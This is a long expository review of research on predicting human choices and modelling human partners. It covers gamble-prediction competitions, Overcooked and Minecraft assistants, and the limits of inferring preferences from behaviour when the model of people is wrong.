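Thomas and colleagues looked for features of the gambles that explained where the two kinds of network disagreed. The raw prizes and probabilities explained 12% of the variation. Adding simple statistics such as the difference in expected value, and then features from psychological research, raised this to 58%. The most informative features all measured how much better one gamble was than the other. The better choice is obvious in some problems, such as when one gamble pays 1 for certain and the other pays 5 or 2. In most such problems, people in the laboratory chose the better gamble at least 84% of the time. Online, the share was sometimes as low as 62%.

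Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers were just choosing less carefully. They adjusted the predictions of the network trained on laboratory data by assuming that 27.6% of online workers guessed at random. For everyone else, they shrank the log-odds of each choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), to 62% of their value, which pulls a prediction towards an even split. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose the better gamble, this reduces the prediction to 86%. Including the guessers gives 0.276 × 50% + 0.724 × 86%, or about 76%.

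These two adjustments closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and the networks trained on choices13k. Estimating them took online data, but learning two numbers is far easier than training a new network. The improvement is good evidence that noise was a large part of the difference, but it doesn't establish that a quarter of the workers were guessing, because many workers who each paid attention part of the time could produce similar totals. The same adjustments raised the prediction error on the laboratory data from 0.53 to 1.43.

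A black-box model may learn the carelessness of the people who supplied its data and predict the same carelessness in everyone. The online workers earned $0.75 plus a small bonus for 20 problems. A network trained only on their choices would underestimate how often an attentive partner picks an obviously better option, and more data from the same workers would increase its confidence in that wrong estimate.

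### The 2018 competition and BEAST-GB

The second competition, in 2018, supplied 210 problems for training and tested entries on 60 new ones. An early account, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019), scored the entries partly by their equivalent number of observations. This is the number of people a researcher would have to watch before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does.

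The winning entry, by Bourgin and four colleagues from the pretraining work, was worth 23.7 people. It combined BEAST with gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. A purely psychological model that relied heavily on BEAST came second. It used no machine learning, was worth 22.7 people and did not predict significantly worse than the winner. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory. It finished 16th and was worth 15.2 people.

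All seven entries that mixed theory with machine learning used the predictions of BEAST or a close variant. This is weaker evidence for BEAST than it seems, because the organisers, some of whom had helped develop the model, had published it as a baseline for entrants to build on. But Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with other theories on problems where participants got no feedback, which should have put it at a disadvantage because its main assumptions concern the effects of feedback. BEAST predicted these choices as well as observing 15 people would have, and a version of prospect theory with random noise did as well as observing 7. The priority heuristic, in which people compare gambles on one feature at a time, was equivalent to observing 0.6 people, so watching a single person would have been more useful. It did badly partly because it predicts that everyone will make the same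 choice, which leads to large errors when people are divided.

How much data a psychological theory saves depends on the theory, and a poor one can be worth less than one observation. Machine learning can partly make up for a poor theory. Every theory predicted better when a random forest used its output as one input among several, but the best theory still gave the best result. Removing either BEAST's predictions or the measures of its separate tendencies also made the winning model worse.

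The winning model is now called BEAST-GB. In the final version of the paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested it on two large datasets, where it predicted choices more accurately than dozens of existing behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. In unfamiliar experimental settings, it also predicted better than forecasts taken directly from people's behaviour in other settings. It predicted well even where BEAST alone did poorly.

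This seems to conflict with the pretraining experiment, in which the theory's advantage almost disappeared once data were plentiful. The reason may be that the two models use the theory differently. Pretraining only gives a network a starting point, which enough human data can overwrite. BEAST-GB receives the theory's predictions as an input for every problem, so its trees only have to learn to correct BEAST's errors. If people in a new experiment depart from BEAST's predictions in familiar ways, those corrections will still apply.

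### Choices that depend on another person

In a strategic game, unlike a gamble, each player's reward depends on what the other player does, as it does for two drivers at a merge. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, recorded 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people in 2,416 such games. Each player chose between two options without knowing the other's choice. Players changed partners after every game and never learned the outcomes.

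Behavioural theories of these games assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. Suppose option A pays you 20 if the other player picks C and 30 if they pick D, while option B pays you 35 if they pick C and 10 if they pick D. A level-1 player assumes that the other player chooses at random, and so prefers A, which pays 25 on average, to B, which pays 22.5. A level-2 player assumes that the other player is at level 1. If C pays the other player more on average, the level-2 player expects C and chooses B for the 35. The theories also allow for noisy choices and a dislike of risk.

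The researchers scored each theory by its improvement over random guessing, as a percentage of a neural network's improvement. Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose the best reply to each other, scored only 22%, while a level-1 theory with noise and risk aversion scored 82%. The network predicted choices clearly better than both theories without any built-in account of how people reason about each other.

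Zhu, Peterson and colleagues then looked for what the theories had missed. They kept a level-2 theory but used a neural network to estimate, for each game, how noisy people's choices were and how noisy they expected others' choices to be. This version reached 96% of the network's improvement, and one that also let the depth of reasoning vary reached 97%. The theory's main error was the assumption that people are equally reliable in every game. People chose less consistently in games that were harder to work out, and in a follow-up experiment they also took longer on them and felt less certain.

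These results show that a network can predict choices better than a theory whose structure is nearly right, but they don't measure how much data the theory would save, because every model compared learned from a very large set of games. The finding about noise also matters for machine partners, because a robot that learns how reliable someone is in an easy task shouldn't assume the same β when the task becomes confusing.

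### Gambles described in words

Outside the laboratory, people seldom see exact probabilities. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, used 1,000 problems in which a language model had rewritten the gambles without numbers. In one problem, the model described a gamble that pays 1 for certain as appealing for its consistency but unable to offer surprisingly high rewards. It described the alternative, which pays 5 with a probability of 23% and 2 otherwise, as an option for risk-takers who want the excitement of a larger gain. The first option is a sensible choice based on these descriptions alone, but nobody who sees the numbers should choose it, because the second always pays more.

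Marantz and Plonsky trained models on 900 of the problems and tested them on the other 100. An average of 31 people had answered each problem.

| Model | Mean squared error × 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on worded and numerical gambles | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on worded gambles | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on worded gambles and synthetic choices from BEAST | 1.23 |
| Language model acting as a participant | 1.70 |
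| Language model acting out personalities based on BEAST | 2.20 |
| Standard machine learning on features based on BEAST | 3.95 |

Here the psychological theory saved no data. Synthetic choices from BEAST, which had helped the small network so much in 2019, made almost no difference to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. The more heavily a model relied on BEAST, the worse it did. On gambles with numbers, BEAST-GB again did better, with an error of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 1.04 for GPT-4o, though that test had only 104 problems.

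BEAST needs prizes and probabilities, which a gamble described only in words doesn't provide. Marantz and Plonsky tried to solve this by having a language model judge, for example, which option had the better worst case, but the descriptions often didn't make that clear. They accept that their translation may have lost important parts of the theory, and that a different theory might do better. Their result shows only that one theory failed in a format it wasn't designed for.

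Before GPT-4o saw the 900 problems, it had already trained on a huge amount of human writing, much of it about what people find tempting or risky. Even the language model that simply played the part of a participant had an error of 1.70, close to what the pretrained network achieved on choices13k with about 100 problems, although the two tests are not strictly comparable. The comparison was therefore between a prior from psychologists and a prior from text. Centaur, the language model presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), adds data from 160 psychology experiments to the prior from text.

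### How much of this carries over to a human partner?

A machine partner, like an entrant in these competitions, often starts with little data about a person whose choices are noisy and not quite rational. A good theory should help most at that stage. The strategic games are even closer to the machine partner's situation, because each player has to guess what the other will do.

But in all these tasks the model predicts choices without influencing them, and the participants don't know about it. In Pearl's terms, the competitions test association, and a model could win one without being able to predict how people would react to an offer of help. The competitions also leave out most of the inverse problem, because the experimenters fix what each outcome pays, whereas an assistant in a kitchen has to infer what the person is trying to achieve. Each choice is either a one-off or a repeat of the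 previous one, so participants don't have to plan a series of different actions.

The models described here also predict what share of a group's choices will go to each option, not what one person will choose. If 60% of choices go to the safe gamble, everyone may be close to undecided, or 60% of people may always choose it and the rest never. A model of the group makes the same prediction in both cases. The difference matters for an assistant with one user, because in the second case a single observation reveals what the user will do next time. The 2018 competition had a separate contest for predicting individuals whose other choices were in the training data. Plonsky and colleagues expected machine learning to need less help from theory there, because entrants effectively had more data to train on.

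The largest obstacle to repeating the 2015 result with a human partner may be the lack of a model like BEAST. BEAST's designers had a narrow task and a long record of experiments showing where earlier theories went wrong. No one has a comparably accurate theory of how people merge in traffic or share a kitchen, and the psychological models engineers use for such tasks are usually much simpler, often little more than a set of goals and a value of β.

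## Does a model of the partner help a machine act alongside people?

The gamble experiments tested only predictions. Researchers have also compared models of people in tasks where a machine acts on its predictions, such as simulated traffic, the cooking game Overcooked and the building game Minecraft. They judged the models by how well the shared task went.

### Merging in front of a simulated driver

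Swamy and colleagues used their merging task to compare model-free, black-box and psychological designs. They used a program in place of a human driver, because letting cars learn from their failures around real people would be expensive and dangerous. In the first experiment, the program planned five steps ahead and chose its movements exactly as the psychological model assumed, so the model only had to learn the driver's weights. The experiment therefore measured how much a psychological model helps when its assumptions are true.

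The automated car earned more reward by moving in front of the driver, who would then slow down, than by waiting to pull in behind. Swamy and colleagues first trained both kinds of model on recordings of the driver alone on the road, then compared five ways of learning.

| Method | Further training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological model | Recordings of the driver near a car moving at constant speed | Merged in front from the start, and improved with data |
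| Black box, from recordings | The same recordings | Kept waiting |
| Black box, from its own driving | The driver's reactions to the car as it acted on its current model | Kept waiting |
| Black box, with ideal examples | Its own driving, plus drives that followed the best possible plan | Reached a similar reward with about ten times as much data, though on average it still let the driver pass first |
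| Model-free | Trial and error | Needed several orders of magnitude more data and still earned far less |

The psychological model could predict the effect of a merge without any examples of one. Its designers had included distance from other cars among the things a driver cares about, and this feature still had some weight after training on solitary driving. Any positive weight implies that a driver will slow down when a car moves in close ahead. The black-box models predicted solitary driving about as well, but the recordings of it contained no link between the driver's movements and another car's plans, so these models predicted that the driver would behave much the same whatever the automated car did.

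Recordings of a car moving at constant speed did not correct this, because they contained only mild reactions. Data from the car's own driving did not correct it either. The model predicted that the driver wouldn't make room, so the car waited. The driver then had no reason to make room, so the new data matched the model's prediction and the car kept waiting. More data of this kind could never reveal the mistake. Pearl's complaint about reinforcement learning applies here, since the car learned only about the actions it tried.

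To get unstuck, the car would have to attempt merges that its model predicts will fail, which is risky with real drivers. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging in front of one another might help instead. They also warn that the psychological model could have got stuck in the same way if it had started differently and the recordings had contained no reactions.

The comparison put the model-free learner at a disadvantage. It had to learn everything by trial and error, while the other cars had the equations for how vehicles move and could plan during the drive. It also used a standard algorithm with default settings, although more data-efficient algorithms exist. So the ranking is probably more reliable than the size of the gap.

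### Drivers who don't fit the model

Swamy and colleagues then altered the simulated driver in eight ways that broke the psychological model's assumptions. They had already tried seven of these in an earlier version of the paper, from January 2019, on a different task in which the automated car started behind the driver and did best by getting the driver to move aside. The table gives the results from that version.

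| Altered driver | How it breaks the model's assumptions | Better design with plenty of data, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Has blind spots | Psychological |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the car angles towards its lane | Psychological |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot | Psychological |
| Bounded controls | Can accelerate and turn only half as sharply | Psychological |
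| Uneven distance | Minds closeness more in some directions than in others | Black box |
| Myopic | Looks one step ahead instead of five | Black box |
| Panicking | Has bounded controls and stops at once if a car comes close behind | Black box |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of automated cars | Not tested |

With the myopic driver, the car using the psychological model settled on changing lanes to get past after about 250 samples, when the car using the black-box model was still hitting the driver. The black-box model began to outperform the psychological model at about 500 samples, and by 2,500 its car could make the driver move aside without fully changing lanes itself. The psychological model was misspecified for this driver and did not improve further. Swamy and colleagues concluded in the abstract that black-box approaches "eventually dominate" given enough data.

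The 2020 version, with the merging task, dropped that conclusion. Even though the black box now trained on ideal examples wherever possible, the psychological model did better at first with every altered driver, and the black box caught up in most cases but never surpassed it.

Swamy and colleagues switched from passing a driver from behind to merging because a car could often pass successfully even when its predictions were wrong. Most wrong predictions had the driver moving out of the way, which still led to the right plan. The older task probably also made it easier for a black-box model to learn from its own driving. An untrained car drove straight at the driver ahead and so collected data on how the driver reacted, whereas in the merging task it held back and collected none.

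### When a wrong prediction gives a better plan

Tests with the aggressive driver showed another reason for the 2020 result. The psychological model predicted that this driver would slow down more than it did. The car using that model therefore merged in front and earned more reward than the car with the black-box model, which did not improve with more data.

The false prediction helped because it offset another error, which was that the car's planner looked only a short way ahead. With made-up numbers, suppose that merging in front of an aggressive driver loses the car 3 points over the next five steps, because the two vehicles get uncomfortably close, but gains it 5 points later. Waiting is worth 0. With accurate predictions, the planner counts only the loss of 3, so the car waits. If the model falsely predicts that the driver will brake, the planner might calculate a gain of 1 within the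 five steps. The car then merges, loses 3, gains 5, and finishes 2 points ahead.

The mistakes may not cancel out on another task, where Swamy and colleagues say a false psychological model might combine particularly badly with a short-sighted planner. The higher reward is also the automated car's own, and a real driver might not welcome the merge. But the result shows that engineers can't choose a model of people by its prediction error alone. An error matters only if it changes what the machine does, and its effect then depends on the rest of the machine.

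Swamy and colleagues also tested models that had trained with the original driver on the altered ones. In both versions of the paper, the psychological model generally transferred better. In the merging task, for example, the myopic and panicking drivers were slower than the original, which made merging easier. The psychological model still predicted that they would make room. The speeds and distances were unlike those in the black box's training data, and its predictions became poor.

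These experiments favour a psychological model when data are scarce or the situation changes. They don't show which approach works better with plentiful data, and Swamy and colleagues still expect black-box models to do better on average given enough of the right kind of data. Every driver was a program the researchers had written, and most differed only slightly from the one the psychological model assumed.

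### An imitation model of people in Overcooked

Experiments with real people are safer in a game. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version of Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both players get 20 points for each soup, so they have to divide up the work and avoid blocking each other.

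By then, AI systems had beaten experts at games such as Go and StarCraft by practising against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. Carroll and colleagues argued that this works less well for cooperation. An opponent's mistake can only help a system that has prepared for the best reply, but a partner's mistake can ruin its plan. In their example, an AI chooses a move that will earn 8 points if its partner responds well, but the partner responds badly and the pair gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

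Carroll and colleagues therefore recorded people playing together, about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They trained a black-box network to copy what people did in each situation, an approach called behaviour cloning. They then used reinforcement learning to train an AI to score well with this network as its partner.

Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of three kinds of AI. One kind had learned by self-play, another had trained within a small population of AI agents, and the third had trained with the imitation model. The AI trained with the imitation model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two kinds in the remaining kitchens. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, and in some cases it scored more with a person than two people did together.

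The self-play AI tended to stick to its own habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The AI trained with the imitation model could lead or follow. Its advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated person, perhaps because real people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

The imitation model was much worse at predicting the real participants than the simulated person, but it still produced a better partner. An inaccurate model caused more trouble for a planner. Carroll and colleagues also built an AI that searched for the best plan given its partner's predicted actions. It did well with an exact model of the simulated person, but it got stuck in loops with the imitation model, which had learned from different recordings of people.

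These results support modelling people, but they don't support any psychological theory, because the experiment did not test one. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the AI improved because a clumsy, unpredictable partner gave it practice in more kinds of situation, rather than because the partner was realistic. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that training one AI in arbitrary kitchens might recover most of the lost performance without human data.

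### Good partners without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) gave more weight to that possibility in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. One of the researchers was Botvinick, who had argued in 2017 that agents should learn their own models. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained, which gave them 96 practice partners of varying skill. Because the agents had learned separately, they also had different habits, such as which way to walk round the kitchen. A new AI then learned to play well with all 96 partners, a method called Fictitious Co-Play.

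In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of partners. Teams with the new AI delivered significantly more soups than teams with an AI that had practised with an imitation model. People also preferred the new AI, though this result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The new AI did better with a simulated person too, even though that simulated person was an imitation model like the one the other AI had practised with.

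Removing the untrained and half-trained partners from training cut the average number of deliveries from 10.6 to 4.7 with the simulated person, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. The number of separately trained agents mattered less. Four of them gave 8.4 deliveries, 32 gave 10.6 and 128 gave 10.8.

The rival AI's model of people was weaker than it could have been. Strouse and colleagues collected about a third less human data for each kitchen than Carroll and colleagues, and the AI practised with a single imitation model instead of 96 varied partners. The experiment therefore shows that practising with varied partners can work better than practising with one mediocre imitation of people, but it does not show that human data have no value. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human data with varied partners.

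Although Fictitious Co-Play is model-free, its designers chose practice partners on the assumption that a person is roughly like an agent that shares the AI's goal but differs in skill and habits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how this assumption can fail. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a person who dislikes onions may want to make tomato soup. An AI trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignored the tomatoes and added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes including practice partners with preferences of their own, which adds a little psychology, though far less than inverse planning uses.

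Other researchers looked for better ways to vary the habits of an AI's training partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four kinds of AI. Only the AI trained with partners designed to follow different conventions beat the average score of 3.25 for people paired with an expert human.

### New kitchens as well as new partners

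Most of these agents practised in the same kitchens where they were later tested. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment much like the one Carroll and colleagues had suggested. The researchers returned to plain self-play, with no human data or varied partners, but constantly changed the kitchen, using a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ layouts.

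A simpler game shows why this might help. Two players have to reach two different squares. If the squares never move, a pair can settle on a fixed habit, such as red going up and blue going down, but each player will fail with a partner who has learned the opposite. When the squares and starting positions change in every game, no fixed habit works for long, so an agent has to learn something more general. Jha and colleagues' agent earned 0.931 of the maximum reward with new partners on a layout it had never practised on, compared with 0.955 for an agent that always responded perfectly.

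In Overcooked, the new agent scored higher with real people than agents that had trained with a varied population in a single kitchen. People also rated it above every other agent in the study. This supports the explanation Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, that broad experience can replace a model of people.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners. The partners were six agents, each saved at three stages of training. The AI also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. To predict that a pot will gain an onion, it must predict that its partner will put one in.

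Each of 73 people played once with each of six kinds of AI, in one of two kitchens. Teams with the new AI scored significantly more than teams with any of the other five, which included the agents from Strouse and colleagues and from Jha and colleagues. The new AI had never practised in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained specially for the kitchen where they were tested. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

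The AI had learned something about its partners without any built-in psychology. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal state contained an estimate of the partner's skill that loosely tracked how much experience people said they had with the game. This estimate seems to have affected what the AI did. In one situation, the closer pot needed two more onions and the farther pot needed only one. With a skilled partner, the AI usually put its onion in the closer pot and left the partner to add the last one. With a less skilled partner, it tended to walk to the farther pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

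So the AI had developed a rough model of people even though it was trained without one. This fits Nayebi's theorem that a capable agent must distinguish between situations when its tasks depend on the difference. Zhang and colleagues caution that the AI represents a partner's general level of skill, not what the partner intends to do next.

The same approach has worked in other recent tests. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), an AI that had practised with varied, imperfect partners also coordinated well with 40 people. Its scores were generally lower with people than with AI partners, partly because some participants had more experience of the game than others.

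### What Overcooked leaves out

Overcooked requires little theory of mind. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so neither has to work out what the other knows. In the usual version they also share a goal, which the designers give the AI, so it doesn't need to infer what the person wants. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game is inadequate for testing coordination with new partners. It introduces a version in which the recipe can change and each cook's view can be limited to the squares next to them.

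Researchers have also rarely tested psychological models in Overcooked with real people. When Yang and colleagues used near-optimal behaviour as a prior, their human partner was a program with some settings fitted to human data. They chose this so that they could study the prior without people adapting to the AI. The study of people's beliefs about an AI's intentions, described earlier, is an exception, and there the richer model of people did help. The success of varied practice partners therefore shows that a machine can cooperate well without psychological theory when the goal is known and everything is visible. It is much weaker evidence that a machine can do so when it has to find out what its partner wants.

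### Helping someone build a house

*AssistanceZero* tests a task of that kind, in which a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft and an AI assistant helps without having seen the plan. The grid of blocks allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for the assistant to compare one by one, the way the kitchen robot compared the sink and the stove. The person and the assistant share a score, which goes up a point for each correct block and down a point for each wrong one.

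A model-free learner did badly at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra help from the researchers, it completed only about 7% of the house. They concluded that it was trying to learn both what the person wanted and what to do about it at the same time, from a very noisy reward.

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions before choosing one. With the same simulated builder, the assistant completed 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from 200 to 158.

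Like inverse planning, the assistant represents the person's goal separately from their actions and represents uncertainty about that goal. But its network learned how goals lead to actions from many games with a simulated builder, rather than from a hand-written model, so its assumptions about people depend on how the researchers designed that builder.

The researchers compared eight simulated builders of three kinds. Two were reward-based and built as efficiently as they could, though one acted with some randomness, much like noisy rationality. Three were imitation models trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people. The other three used piKL, a method that starts with an imitation model's predictions and then plans ahead, favouring actions that are both human-like and useful for finishing the house. The table compares the best predictor of each kind with real people.

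| Simulated builder | Error in predicting people building alone (lower is better) | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based builder was far too efficient to resemble people and predicted their actions badly. The imitation model best predicted the next action, but when it built a house by itself, small errors accumulated and it fell well behind people. Adding planning made its single predictions slightly worse but its overall pace much more realistic. When the researchers trained an assistant with each builder and tested it with all the others, the assistants trained with imitation plus planning generally did best, and those trained with the reward-based builders did worst.

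As in the merging task, the most accurate predictor was not the most useful model, but for a different reason. An assistant has to work with someone for a whole house, so it needs practice with a builder that makes progress like a person, not just one whose next move is likely. The successful builder was partly psychological because it assumed that people act to reach a goal, but it learned everything else about their behaviour from data. The failure of the reward-based builders counts against treating people as nearly optimal, but the researchers did not test a richer theory, such as one with limits on memory or planning.

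Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone.

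People were especially impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. The imitation assistant had few examples of this to learn from, because only half of the 18 recorded sessions included a human helper. A larger set of examples might have narrowed the gap between the two assistants.

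The participants could display the plan of the finished house on the screen, and the plan never changed, so the assistant had to discover a fixed goal that the person already knew in detail. Someone designing their own house may not know what they want until they see part of it, and neither the assistant nor the simulated builders allowed for that.

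## What happens when the psychological model is wrong?

People who built houses with the Minecraft assistant could correct it by removing blocks. But if an assistant's model of a person is false and still fits everything the person has done so far, the assistant can't count on such corrections and may have no sign of the mistake until the situation changes.

### A preference for coffee

Suppose an office drinks machine offers a user coffee or tea each morning, with coffee already selected. The user takes coffee 90% of the time. The machine's model assumes noisy rationality and ignores defaults, so the chance of coffee depends only on u, the strength of the user's preference for coffee over tea:

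P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

This equals 90% when u is ln 9, or about 2.2 units. But it also equals 90% if the user actually prefers tea by 1 unit and preselecting a drink adds 3.2 units to its appeal. When coffee is the default, it then has an advantage of 3.2 − 1 = 2.2 units.

| Explanation | Coffee is the default | No default | Tea is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers coffee by 2.2, unaffected by defaults | 90% coffee | 90% coffee | 90% coffee |
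| Prefers tea by 1, default effect of 3.2 | 90% coffee | 27% coffee | 1.5% coffee |

Observing more mornings with coffee as the default can't separate the two explanations, because both give every choice the same probability. But the extra data does narrow the machine's estimate of u. The 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.9 after 100 choices, and from 2.13 to 2.26 after 10,000. The true value, −1, is outside both intervals.

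This happens because Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses in the model, and here all of them assume that defaults have no effect. Suppose the machine initially considers a preference of 2.2 for coffee and a preference of 1 for tea equally likely. After ten choices, nine of them coffee, the odds would be about 7,000 to 1 in favour of the coffee preference. In general, a misspecified model settles on the parameters whose predictions come closest to the observed behaviour, and these may be far from the truth about the person.

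### Can behaviour alone reveal what someone wants?

Changing the default would expose the machine's mistake, but some mistakes would go undetected in every situation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward, which is what they want, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all their biases. They prove that even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation can't recover the two parts. For any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour, if only one that produces it whatever the reward is.

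Such a planner sounds contrived, but preferring simple explanations does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any full explanation contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn a program for the behaviour into one of several absurd explanations, so these are among the simplest available. In these explanations, the person wants nothing and acts by rote, wants exactly what they do at every moment, or wants the opposite and chooses as badly as possible.

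A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also has an opposite that can be described at almost the same length. For example, the behaviour of a person who likes coffee and chooses fairly well also fits a person who hates coffee and chooses fairly badly. A machine that used the second explanation would try to keep the person who likes coffee away from it.

The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because human biases are so detailed. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if they are wrong about this, the mirror image is enough to show that simplicity can't be used to determine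 what a person wants.

The result rules out inferring preferences without any assumptions about how people plan. It doesn't affect prediction, because all these explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions needed to infer preferences "normative assumptions", and point out that people must share some, since they often agree about what others want. The expectation that agents pursue goals efficiently, which Lake and colleagues attribute to infants, would be one. The assumptions may not have to be strong.

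### Learning biases instead of assuming them

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to rely on only weak assumptions. They simulated six kinds of people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly. The other five either looked only a short way ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, took detours to avoid temptation, underestimated the risk of slipping off course, or overestimated it. Each kind was simulated with and without random errors.

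A neural network served as the planner, predicting a person's moves from a grid and its rewards. To infer unknown rewards, the researchers searched for those that made the network's predictions match the observed moves. They tried two ways around the impossibility result. In the first, they gave the network the rewards for 7,000 grids so that it could learn the person's biases first. In the second, they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted it to the person while inferring the rewards.

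The table shows what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards, averaged over the six kinds of people.

| Model of the person | People without random errors | People with random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns biases from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
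| Network, learns biases from a near-perfect start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learns biases with neither aid | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning algorithm, assumes perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than either fixed assumption, but only with some help. The network with neither aid inferred almost useless rewards, although it was the best at predicting moves. It predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves in grids with new walls, compared with 64% for the network that started as a near-perfect planner. It had learned a planner and rewards that were each wrong but together reproduced the behaviour.

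Shah and colleagues concluded that learning people's biases helped little compared with what was lost by using a network, which only approximates planning. This is true for people who make no random errors, with whom the exact algorithm did best. But the exact algorithm earned only 9% with two of the kinds of people who did make random errors, so learning compares better on average than the conclusion suggests. The people were all simulated, and each used the same planner in every grid, whereas real people may have different biases in different tasks.

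An observer who knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more about their preferences than if the person were rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever the rewards nearby are worth, so their path reveals nothing about which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one they prefer.

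### How much does a small error matter?

No one will ever have a perfect model of people, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about their preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved results supporting both answers.

The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as steering. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who differs only slightly from the model in every situation but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof constructs a person who departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which real people are unlikely to do.

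The encouraging result limits the average error:

E[‖inferred reward − true reward‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D]

Here D measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones, and c measures how sharply the predictions change with the reward. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The result requires, roughly, that once increasing a reward has made an action less attractive, increasing it further never makes that action more attractive. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this fails.

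The formula measures the model's error using the predictions the model would make if it knew the person's true reward. In the coffee example, the fitted model predicts perfectly while coffee is the default. But given the true preference for tea, it would predict a 27% chance of coffee instead of 90%. The formula uses that gap, which an engineer can't measure without knowing the true preference.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in three grid worlds and three versions of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. With simulated biases, such as short-sightedness, small errors in the model never produced large errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players,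 treated it as the true human, and mixed its behaviour into a near-optimal model in different proportions. The more human behaviour the model contained, the better it inferred where the player was trying to land. But this mixing moves the model directly towards the person's true behaviour, which researchers can do only if they already know that behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to two choices in Hong and colleagues' proof. It assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. It also measures the distance between reward functions by their numerical values, although two functions can be numerically close and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead compare the rankings, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite.

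By this measure, an error in β does no harm, because it stretches or shrinks the inferred rewards without changing their order. This is consistent with the earlier kitchen robot example, because Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour completely. The robot had seen only three steps, so the assumed β determined how sure it was.

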